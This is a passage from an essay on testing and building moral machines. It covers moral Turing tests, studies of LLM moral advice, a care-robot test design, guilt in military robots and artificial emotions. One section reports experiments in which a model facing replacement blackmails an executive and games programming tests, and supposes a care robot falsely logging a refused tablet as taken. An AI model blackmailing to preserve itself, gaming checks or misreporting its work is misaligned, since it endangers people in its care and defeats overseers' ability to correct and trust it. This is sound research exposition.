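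*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the more modest claim that passing is good enough evidence that an artificial intelligence acts morally. On this view, a machine that fails may still act morally. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test examines conversation, while morality is mainly about what an agent does. A swindler, for example, can talk convincingly about honesty. The comparative version of the test was meant to address this by having judges compare actions. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes a small simulated world in which an agent has to trade off profit against fair dealing. Most experiments with language models, however, have used written answers.

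### How people rate moral answers

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers asked GPT-4 and 68 students on an introductory philosophy course whether ten acts were wrong and why. Five were moral offences, such as hitting a pizza boy, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best student answer to each question but took GPT-4's first answer. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters because its original answers were much longer than the students'.

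A representative sample of 286 Americans then compared the answers in pairs without being told that a computer had written half of them, and only seven guessed. The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, agreed with them more, and thought their author was the better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly.

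The preference for GPT-4 was consistent across participants but fairly small. Scores on each question could range from −10, for favouring GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for favouring the student in all ten. The median was −3 for intelligence and −1.4 for overall quality.

The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They did so correctly about 71% of the time. GPT-4 failed a version of the original test while passing the comparative one, the combination that worried Allen, Varner and Zinser. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of its answers may have given it away. That is possible, but 70% of participants said they had noticed differences in word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

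Advice from an expert ethicist is a higher standard for comparison than advice from undergraduates. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, though not significantly more nuanced. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* also reports a first experiment, in which people slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants.

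Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out two weaknesses in this evidence. Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, and laypeople may miss subtle faults in an argument. They therefore used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate so that differences in style wouldn't decide the result. Their 187 participants included 69 business students and 18 experts (academics, pastors and a rabbi).

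Participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and the philosopher Appiah's about equally useful. Those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it in 59.6% of cases, experts in 55.5% and business students in 51.3%, but only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made these choices, too few to show whether experts in general would prefer GPT-4's advice or Appiah's.

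In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues examined how knowing the source of advice affected people's preferences. One group, asked before seeing any advice, said they would rather have a human expert's in 72.6% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with correct labels and preferred Appiah's in 53.2% of cases. A third group read them without labels and preferred Appiah's in 46.3%.

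People's beliefs about whether a person or a machine wrote an answer affect how much they agree with it, even when those beliefs are wrong. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family, both now obsolete. They showed these answers to 153 other people and paid them for each source they identified correctly. These judges were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. In the hardest dilemmas, which involved harming someone in person, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. But overall, they agreed less with any answer they *thought* a machine had written.

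### Good answers for bad reasons

A high rating shows that people liked an answer, which is useful if the machine's job is to write an advice column. It doesn't show how the machine produced the answer. Raters would give "Don't hit him, because it would hurt" the same score whether it came from a system that represents the pizza boy's pain and counts it against hitting, or from one that has read thousands of similar sentences and would produce this one even if the "boy" were a punchbag.

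Raters also respond to things unrelated to morality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the model seems morally superior because of its style. The experiment by Meincke and colleagues reduces this worry, since GPT-4 imitated Appiah's style. It doesn't remove the problem of reasons, though, because a model can learn from a philosopher's columns which conclusions he tends to reach without learning what would support them in a new case.

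Aharoni and colleagues are cautious about their result. GPT-4 could distinguish moral from conventional offences, but they note that criminal psychopaths can too, which conflicts with Blair's finding. They compare the model with psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music". The comparison is suggestive, but a rating experiment can't support it, because a machine that knew both might have written the same ten answers.

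Asking the machine for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, since its answer may be what Brophy calls "sound confabulation".

### Performance and competence

Moral performance is doing or saying the right thing on a given occasion. Moral competence is the ability to do this by registering the considerations that matter, so it should carry over to new cases. A child who has only memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve will do as well as one who can multiply until someone asks for 13 × 14. This difference matters for a care robot because it needs functional morality mainly in situations that nobody foresaw.

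Brophy argues that earlier accounts of competence, including Graff's, put too much weight on inner capacities such as understanding principles and having moral intentions. He instead defines competence as reliable behaviour, together with acceptable explanations and a readiness to change when people correct the machine. He cites Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". Brophy's ten criteria are meant to measure competence in this sense.

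Reliability is always relative to a range of cases. If a clinic tests a model on 1,000 ordinary messages and it handles 990 of them well, the clinic has evidence of how reliable the model is on ordinary messages. It still has to find out whether the model will do as well when a patient describes an unusual symptom as a joke.

A close match with human judgements can still hide errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two ChatGPT models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 cases. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A care robot with this fault could rank every incident correctly and still call a nurse for a minor one, such as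 a spilt drink.

The Moral Competence Test, a psychological test meant for people, presents a dilemma with arguments for and against a decision. Its C-index, which runs from 0 to 100, is higher when people rate the arguments by their moral quality, including those that oppose their own opinion. In *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, researchers ran the test 100 times in 2023. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 19.3 and ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 29.0, which they describe as medium competence. The standard deviation was about 11 for each model, so the same model could look quite competent on one run and poor on the next. Those models are out of date, but the variation is a reason to repeat any such test many times.

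Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, would rather verify a machine's design than rely on its behaviour. They argue that builders should make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent how it bases its decisions on norms. An inspector can verify the design of a care robot that has a page of written rules, but a language model has no such page, so testers have to change its inputs to learn what its decisions depend on.

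### Changing one detail at a time

The simplest such test changes something that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study of language models' choices about self-driving cars whose brakes had failed. In one scenario, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. The earlier study had inferred from such choices which kinds of people each model preferred to spare.

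Oh and Demberg gave LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model, 50,000 scenarios and then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed. When they listed Case 2 before Case 1, it chose Case 1 far more often, regardless of who died in it. The original scenarios had also distributed people's characteristics unevenly between the labels, so a model that merely favoured one label could seem to favour a group of people, such as the young.

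Small changes of wording shifted the preferences of every model Oh and Demberg tested, though the models did well when one option was plainly better. Some of the answers counted as invalid were refusals to choose because people would die in both cases. Oh and Demberg regard these as good answers in principle but had to exclude them from the scoring. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, and a developer can easily check by running the same test.

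Passing this test is necessary but easy, since a machine that always chose to swerve would never be misled by a label. The harder test is to change a detail that should matter and check whether the decision changes. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* found that two language models' answers to 12 moral scenarios depended on context and didn't simply favour the greatest total benefit. But the scenarios differ in many ways at once, so this result doesn't show which detail the models responded to.

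*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* varies people's characteristics across many car scenarios. For each characteristic, it calculates how much more often a model spares people with it than people without it, averaged over everything else. If a model spared law-abiding people in 90% of its choices between them and lawbreakers, the difference would be 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1). Most models in the GPT-4o family scored 0.8 on this characteristic, while people scored 0.4. For sparing the young over the old, the models scored lower than people (0.2 against 0.5).

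Unlike ratings, these figures show which factors a decision depends on, but not whether it should depend on them. For example, an elderly pedestrian may reasonably prefer the way the models weigh age to the way the public does.

Testers need moral judgement to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones. Garcia and colleagues used dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Their participants were more willing to sacrifice one person to save the five in impersonal cases, such as operating a switch, than in personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The newer of the two models they tested was more sensitive to this difference than the participants were. If using someone's body as a brake is morally worse than diverting a trolley, the model responded to a relevant detail. If only the number of deaths counts, the detail was irrelevant and the model failed the test,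 as most people did. It is therefore best to begin with details whose relevance hardly anyone disputes, such as whether a tablet will poison the patient.

### A two-way test for the care robot

A robot that is good at reading distress could do well on an ordinary test without responding to harm, because distress and harm usually occur together. To find out which one the robot responds to, testers have to vary each while keeping the other the same.

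Suppose the woman's prescription is for 5 mg and an actress plays her part with dummy tablets. In the harmful scenes, the label in the dispenser reads 10 mg, so the robot can discover the error without looking at her face. The testers feed the robot's camera one recording of her calm and one of her crying, so each reaction is identical every time it is used. If the robot asks why she is crying, she always says it is her husband's anniversary. She never refuses the tablet, because a refusal would give the robot a reason to stop whatever the dose.

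The testers first keep the dose at 10 mg and change the patient's reaction from calm to tears. They then keep the tears and change the dose to 5 mg. They add a last scene, with the right dose and a calm patient, to detect a robot that never gives anybody a tablet. The table shows what three kinds of robot would do. The third follows the rule "give the tablet at eight unless she refuses".

| Dose | Her reaction | Robot that tracks harm | Robot that tracks displeasure | Robot with the fixed rule |
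|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (harmful) | Calm | Holds the tablet back and calls the nurse | Gives the tablet | Gives the tablet |
| 10 mg (harmful) | Cries | Holds it back, calls the nurse and asks what is wrong | Holds it back | Gives the tablet |
| 5 mg (correct) | Cries | Asks what is wrong, then offers the tablet | Holds it back | Gives the tablet |
| 5 mg (correct) | Calm | Gives the tablet | Gives the tablet | Gives the tablet |

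The robot that tracks harm still asks about her tears, but it doesn't use them to decide whether she gets the tablet. Testers should therefore record whether the robot asks about her tears separately from whether she gets the tablet.

Real robots will rarely fit one column perfectly. Imagine that the testers run each scene 20 times and a robot holds the tablet back as follows:

| | Calm | Cries | Total |
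|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 26 of 40 |
| 5 mg | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 40 |
| Total | 9 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 38 of 80 |

The effect of the harm is the difference between the two rows, 26/40 − 12/40 = 0.35. The effect of her reaction is the difference between the two columns, 29/40 − 9/40 = 0.50. For a robot that tracked only harm, these effects would be 1 and 0. This robot's behavior depends more on her tears than on the dose, and it gave the calm woman a double dose in 12 of 20 runs.

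A test that used only the scenes in which tears and harm go together would have hidden this. In those scenes the robot was right in 18 of 20 runs with the double dose and 19 of 20 with the correct one, or 92.5% of the time. Over all four scenes it was right in 54 of 80 runs (67.5%). Twenty runs per scene are too few for a precise estimate. A robot that withheld 8 of 20 double doses from a calm patient might withhold between about 22% and 61% of them in the long run.

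A robot that ignored the tears may have failed to detect them or given them no weight, and a poor score doesn't show which. The testers should be able to tell from the robot's logs, provided the builders record the emotion software's output. When a language model controls the robot, the testers should also repeat each scene with irrelevant changes, such as listing the dose before or after the patient's name. If such a change alters the robot's decision, they can't yet trust either of the two effects.

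A good score can mislead too, because the designers may have written a rule to hold back the tablet if the label and the prescription differ. A robot with this rule would hold back every double dose and give every correct one, but it would still be only operationally moral. To find out whether it can do more, the testers need to use harms that its designers didn't list. The woman might cheerfully mention that she has started drinking grapefruit juice every morning, which is dangerous with some blood pressure drugs. In a matching scene, she says the same about tea. If the robot holds back the tablet and asks the pharmacist about the juice, but gives her the tablet as usual after hearing about the tea, a rule about doses can't explain the difference.

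## Whether a moral machine needs emotions of its own

A care robot that withholds a tablet because of grapefruit juice has responded to a possible harm, perhaps without anything like worry. Worry might still be useful to it, even if that worry were only functional and not felt. Writers on machine ethics disagree about whether such states would improve or worsen a machine's conduct, and about whether the outward signs of emotion would be enough. Some add that only a machine with a living or vulnerable body could have real emotions.

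### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks military robots could behave better than soldiers, partly because their designers can leave out fear, anger and frustration. He points out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom may shoot because hesitating could be fatal, but a robot can wait and look again. Stress also leads people to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

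Arkin cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. This doesn't prove that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy combat was associated with both mistreatment and, presumably, anger. Some other findings have little to do with emotion. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. A robot without emotions could still treat civilians badly if its makers, like most of those surveyed, didn't agree with this.

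Arkin's article also contains evidence that emotions restrain people. He cites the observation that those who kill from a great distance can pretend their victims aren't human, and so feel no regret. If people kill more easily when they feel no regret, a robot's lack of regret is hardly an advantage.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin argues that robots need models of the emotions that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls moral. These include guilt and shame about one's own conduct, compassion for people who suffer, gratitude, and anger at what others do. For robots that look after children or elderly people, Arkin hopes to add compassion, sympathy and remorse. Haidt's moral emotions thus include anger, which Arkin wants to keep out of combat robots. The two articles are compatible if Arkin objects to particular emotions in particular jobs. A soldier's anger at the enemy endangers civilians,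 but if he is angry at a comrade for beating a prisoner, he may protect the prisoner.

### Emotional behaviour without emotions

Mark Coeckelbergh, who compared rule-following robots to psychopaths, has the opposite worry. In *Moral appearances* (2010), he argues that such robots would be dangerous. But he doesn't think engineers can simply add emotions, because current robots lack consciousness, mental states and feelings, and it isn't clear how we could ever establish that a robot had them. He suggests that future robots might instead learn to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral. He argues that this is less of a fraud than it sounds because human morality relies on appearances too. The woman with the care robot trusts her nurse because of how the nurse speaks and behaves, though she has never inspected the nurse's feelings.

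The emotions a robot appears to have affect whether it can do its job. A patient might not take a dangerous test result seriously if the robot announced it in the voice it uses for the weather forecast. But a nurse's worried voice is informative because the worry also makes her come back an hour later to check on the patient. A designer can give a robot the voice without the checking. A robot that apologises sadly for every missed dose but keeps missing doses looks more moral, for a day or two, than one that silently corrects its schedule.

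Coeckelbergh could reply that a convincing appearance has to include what the robot does over months. That is a good reply, but it makes the designer's task harder. To keep up the appearance that long, the robot needs something inside it that makes it check again, and that mechanism would serve part of the function of worry.

A machine's display of emotion can also be dangerously convincing. Arkin notes that artificial emotions are designed to encourage attachment to machines, and that some critics think this detaches people from reality. For example, a woman who believes her robot would be hurt if she refused a tablet might swallow it out of kindness.

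### Setting priorities and learning

The case for functional emotions depends on what emotions do. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, describe two functions of emotions. Emotions help people interpret a situation, for example as threatening or as somebody's fault, and then reorganise how the mind works. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and makes it easier to remember. Guilt moves people to repair what they have done. These changes last longer than a reflex but fade as the situation resolves.

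Suppose the care robot is sorting laundry and updating its records when the woman starts to choke. It should drop both tasks, call for help, watch her closely for the rest of the evening and remember what she was eating. A programmer could write an interrupt for choking, but not for every emergency. A single internal state that any sign of serious danger can trigger, and that changes many processes at once, would also cover emergencies that nobody listed. The robot needs such a state for much the same reason it needs functional morality. It also needs the state to learn, because it has to register that an evening went badly before it can do better, as in the emotion model that Balkenius and colleagues propose.

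Whether to call this state fear or only a priority setting is partly a dispute about words, since a state that did all of this would be a functional emotion whatever the engineers called it. The dispute is also about how much of the human pattern a machine should copy. Fear narrows people's attention partly because they can't attend to everything, and a frightened person may not notice a pan burning on the stove. A robot with enough computing power could watch the woman's breathing and the stove at the same time, so its designers should copy the urgency of fear but need not copy the narrowed attention.

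### A robot with simulated guilt

Engineers have built one such moral emotion, guilt, in simulation. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that uses guilt to change an armed robot's behaviour. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) explains the mechanism in detail.

The robot has two ethical components. A "governor" checks every proposed attack against the laws of war and estimates the damage to civilians and their property. After an attack, the "adaptor" compares the actual damage of each type, *dᵢ*, with the estimate, *d̂ᵢ*. It adds guilt whenever the difference exceeds a tolerance *tᵢ*:

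*dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ*

Criticism from human operators can also add guilt. The amount comes from a formula adapted from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

*Guilt = a(β − θ)*

Here *β* is the guilt-inducing power of the situation, a weighted sum of four kinds of damage plus a term for the operators' input. *θ* is the robot's guilt threshold. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and can be lower for missions of greater military importance.

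In one simulated mission, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily, to show how the calculation works.

| Damage | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 1 | 50 | 50 |
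| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target justified | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows are grades of severity, not counts. The contributions add up to 77 and the mission has medium importance (*a* = 0.75), so the robot's guilt rises by 57.75. The threshold and the operators' term do not affect this example.

As guilt accumulates, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100 it can't fire anything, though it can still carry out reconnaissance. A second attack with the same results would bring the total to 115.5. Guilt never falls during a mission, and the robot gets its weapons back only after a review, unless an operator overrides the restriction and takes responsibility for doing so.

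This safeguard is sensible because it will probably reduce the damage a robot does after its estimates have proved wrong, even if nobody yet knows why they were wrong. An inspector can also check every number. The variable functions partly like an emotion, since it persists and limits what the robot can do. But it doesn't direct the robot's attention or, in the published design, correct the faulty estimates.

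Arkin and colleagues state that the robot doesn't experience guilt as a person might. Several other parts of guilt are missing too. According to Emotion Researcher's *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Guilt*, people usually feel guilty about particular acts for which they take responsibility. The adaptor adds the results of different acts into one total that doesn't identify who died, and it doesn't account for who was responsible. If the building collapsed because the enemy had stored explosives in it, the robot's guilt would rise just the same. Nor does guilt lead the robot to repair any harm, for example by calling a medic for the survivors.

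The formula also contains some disturbing moral judgements. If the robot correctly predicted ten civilian deaths, its self-assessment would add no guilt, because the damage didn't exceed the estimate. The governor should have blocked the attack if those deaths were unjustified, but a decent soldier may feel terrible even about deaths that the law permits. If the mission were important enough for *a* to be 0.25, the two deaths and the damaged building would add only 19.25 points, so the robot could do the same harm several more times before it lost all its weapons.

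Arkin and Ulam believe that the method could extend to the care of elderly people. The restrictions would need to work differently there. An armed robot is usually safer when it stops firing, but a care robot that lost permission to offer tablets, and then to enter the bedroom, would leave a patient without medicine. Its guilt would have to add duties, such as calling a nurse and reporting what went wrong.

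### Bodies with something to lose

Some researchers think a variable like this could never be a real emotion because nothing is at stake for the robot. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues that robots lack the living body on which human morality depends. Others think engineers could build something close enough to a living body. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio object that most work on intelligent machines does not specify whose goals the machine is pursuing. They want the machine to have its own goal of self-preservation, as living things do. Organisms stay alive through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within safe limits.

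Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Man and Damasio's view that feelings are signals that something needs repair. An ordinary robot doesn't need such signals, but one that could sense its own condition and vulnerability would have a use for them. Man and Damasio expect soft robotics and deep learning to make such machines easier to build.

Man and Damasio later joined Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) in applying the idea to morality. They argue that artificial empathy has focused on recognising and performing emotions and neglected affect, which encourages sociopathic behaviour. Safe robots, in their view, must be vulnerable and fully empathic. An article from USC Dornsife, a college at their university, adds that human sociopaths at least fear what may happen to them, but neither pain nor fear of death inhibits an AI system.

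Giving a robot a vulnerable body and concern for its own condition conflicts with Arkin's argument. He wants robots that don't mind being destroyed, so that they can hesitate before shooting, and the same indifference would help a care robot enter a burning bedroom. Concern for oneself also doesn't necessarily lead to concern for others. Wasps maintain themselves, and psychopathic people can suffer physically, but neither group is known for caring about others' suffering. A vulnerable body is therefore not enough for moral conduct. The proposal also requires the robot's concern for its own condition to extend to other people's.

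It is harder to say whether a moral machine needs a vulnerable body. People who think it does can argue that a robot with nothing to lose has only the goals others gave it, and would drop them as soon as someone reprogrammed it. But people get many of their goals from their parents, and a goal's origin doesn't determine how well it guides behaviour. If they mean that only a vulnerable body could make emotions felt, their claim is about whether a machine can be sentient rather than what emotions do.

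### Emotion concepts in a language model

Language models have no bodies, but *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, contains something that influences its behaviour much as emotions influence ours. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the model.

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "guilty". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word itself. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. They averaged these over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. This produced a vector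 for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's activations. The further the activations point in the "afraid" direction, the more active the concept of fear is.

In one check, researchers gave a model a message from a user who had taken a painkiller, felt great and wanted help getting more. When they raised the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the model's "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user still sounded happy. The vector was responding to the danger of the dose, not just to the user's mood.

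The researchers then added a small amount of a vector to the model's activations while it worked, or subtracted it. In one scenario, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than is possible without cheating, but it can pass the tests with a trick that gives wrong answers on other lists. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail or the trick when the researchers added or subtracted the same modest amount of one vector.

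| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The effect on cheating was similar across seven programming tasks. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model for the blackmail test because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested.

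These results support Arkin's view that some emotions lead to bad decisions, even in a machine that no one can frighten in the ordinary sense. Strong anger also ruined the model's planning, so that it told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. But making the model less "nervous" led it to blackmail more and express fewer moral reservations, so an engineer who removed every unpleasant emotion might also remove some restraints. Making the model more "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. When one user believed that his paintings predicted disasters, the more "loving" model called this "a profound gift". Making the model less happy, loving or calm produced needlessly harsh replies.

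The cheating experiment shows that judging machines by the emotions they appear to have can be misleading. The more "desperate" model cheated every time on the list-adding task, but its written reasoning seemed composed and methodical, with no clear sign of desperation.

The blackmail test should also worry those who want machines to value their own survival. When the researchers made the model more "desperate", it reasoned that threatening the executive was its only chance to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly answer that they propose vulnerability together with empathy, and that a model playing a threatened assistant has no body and nothing to lose. But they would need to show that empathy would outweigh self-preservation when the two conflicted.

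Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", but they don't claim that the model feels anything or that its emotions work as human ones do. They accept that many other factors contribute to behaviour such as blackmail. The vectors aren't specific to Claude, because the model uses the same ones for the user and for characters in stories. It probably acquired most of them by learning to predict human writing. The researchers didn't find a lasting mood. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, although the model can draw on earlier text to activate the same emotion again.

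### Are they emotions or only concepts?

Goldenberg and Gross think "functional emotions" is too strong a term because they see little sign in the model of the two functions they consider essential. Their objection is not that the model has no face, heartbeat or feelings.

Their first objection is that the vectors are too consistent. In humans, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and on different occasions, because the brain constructs the emotion anew each time. A fixed "fear" vector seems to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself. This objection is hard to reconcile with their own view that an emotion doesn't need a biological basis. If only the function matters, a machine could perform it with a more regular mechanism than a brain uses. The painkiller test also shows that the model's response depends on how it interprets the situation,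 which is the flexibility they want.

Their second, stronger objection is that fear changes how a person thinks as well as what she says, while the model's structure stays the same whatever emotion is active. They see only a different choice of words in the model, without narrower attention, faster decisions or a lasting change in motivation. But attention could still change within a fixed structure. A language model recalculates, for each new word, how much to draw on each part of the earlier text, and an active "desperate" vector could affect that calculation. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured what the model wrote and chose, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

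Goldenberg and Gross say they would be convinced by emotion-like states that produce sustained changes across several processes at once. They compare this with a crowd facing a common threat, which can have a collective fear that no single body contains. Researchers could look for such changes in a language model by briefly raising the "afraid" vector at the start of a long task. They could then measure whether the model draws more on the threatening parts of the text and settles on a plan sooner, and whether these effects continue after they stop raising the vector.

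A builder can use the vectors before this question is answered. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring them while a model is in use, and calling in a human or checking the model's work more closely when the "desperate" vector becomes unusually active. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, compares this to psychiatric monitoring. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against simply training a model not to express bad emotions, since it might learn to hide them instead.

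Suppose a language model controls the care robot and has been told to make sure the woman takes her tablet by nine. At five to nine, she has refused three times. If the model behaves as Claude did with the impossible program, it might record the tablet as taken. Its tone with her could stay gentle, so neither she nor the nurse would notice anything wrong. A monitor might catch the change in time, but it would be better to give the robot an instruction it can always follow honestly, such as to offer the tablet and report what happened.

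## Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

A monitor could show a nurse that the robot's "desperate" vector was unusually active, but not whether the robot felt desperate. The nurse doesn't need to know that to keep the woman safe. Some philosophers, however, think that a machine which feels nothing can't act for moral reasons or deserve blame, however well it behaves. If they are right, such a machine can never be a full moral agent, which is what "moral agent" means in this dispute. Their opponents reply that feelings help humans act morally but aren't what makes them moral agents.

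### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human molecule for molecule and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers usually discuss zombies to test physicalism, the theory that everything is physical. If zombies are possible, consciousness must be more than the workings of a body.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks what morality requires by imagining a being that acts much as we do but feels no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. This "moral zombie" gives to charity, protects vulnerable people, betrays friends and insults strangers. It can clearly do good and harm, but so can a hurricane, which isn't a moral agent. Véliz concludes that we can't coherently think of a moral zombie as a moral agent either.

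Véliz thinks the same is true of algorithms, which resemble zombies in a limited way. They select job candidates and estimate who is likely to commit a crime, but there is little evidence that they feel anything. She admits that she can't prove they don't, but she can't prove it about rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. If she is right, Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category, since only something sentient could identify moral problems and respond adequately to them.

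Her argument depends on three claims:

- An entity that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict pain on someone.
- An entity that feels nothing can't value anything.
- An entity that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.

To support the claim about pain, Véliz imagines someone asking a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given, since it has no idea what hurting is like. She thinks some acquaintance with pleasure and pain is enough, even without experience of the same pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. This acquaintance gives us what she calls an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine the results, and we flinch at the thought of injuring someone because we remember being hurt.

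The claim about valuing concerns motivation. A care robot might give the patient's comfort a weight of 0.7 and her safety a weight of 0.9. These weights would influence what it did, but Véliz thinks they would be only items on a list, because neither comfort nor safety would matter to the robot. She follows Hume, who held that beliefs can't move us to act without some passion or sentiment. Misselhorn also starts from Hume, but she accepts quasi-desires that involve no experience, so the two disagree about whether an agent has to feel the state that moves it to act.

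To illustrate acting for reasons, Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, which has no desire to relieve aching arms. Nor can anyone persuade an algorithm to change its goal. Some American for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find poor people who might pay for a diploma of little or no value. The algorithms couldn't question whether preying on these people was right, or leave for more ethical work.

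This last argument has weakened since 2021. A language model can change its plan when a user gives it a good argument, and it may refuse to write a misleading advertisement for a college. Véliz could reply that developers trained it to do both. But parents and teachers also train children to listen to reasons, and we don't usually conclude that the children can't act for reasons.

### Véliz's replies to objections

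A functionalist about morality would say that to be a moral agent is to act like one. Véliz doubts that engineers will ever build a complete functional equivalent of a human moral agent, because machines follow instructions that are only proxies for moral reasons. For example, a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children, and adding exceptions leads to the problem that Graff found with written rules. Like Graff's argument, Véliz's may not apply to machines that learn from examples. It also doesn't apply to a true moral zombie, which would vaccinate a child just as a doctor would.

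Véliz's greater worry, which Fritz and colleagues share, is that the people behind harmful algorithms will escape responsibility. Locking a robot in a cell to punish it would be only for show, because the robot doesn't value freedom. This worry is a good reason not to call today's machines moral agents, but a term can be accurate even if using it has bad consequences. A robot's responsibility also needn't cancel its maker's, just as a hospital can share the blame for a nurse's mistake if it gave her too many patients.

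Others might argue that machines can have motives of their own, citing Steve Omohundro's 2008 prediction that advanced AI systems would develop "basic drives" to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. Véliz considers the word "drive" misleading, because such a system would pursue these goals without feeling drawn to them.

A critic might also say that algorithms aren't yet moral agents because they aren't intelligent enough, not because they lack sentience. Véliz replies that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She adds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that psychopaths can be intelligent without appreciating moral reasons.

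Psychopaths are an awkward example for her because they are sentient. She answers that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, because an agent may also need moral emotions such as guilt. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which might mean that a weak sense of one's own pain makes it harder to care about other people's. But a correlation among sentient people can't show what would be true of an agent that felt nothing.

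### Blame without shame

Kenneth Himma reaches a similar conclusion by considering how we treat moral agents. On the usual view, which he describes in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves several abilities:

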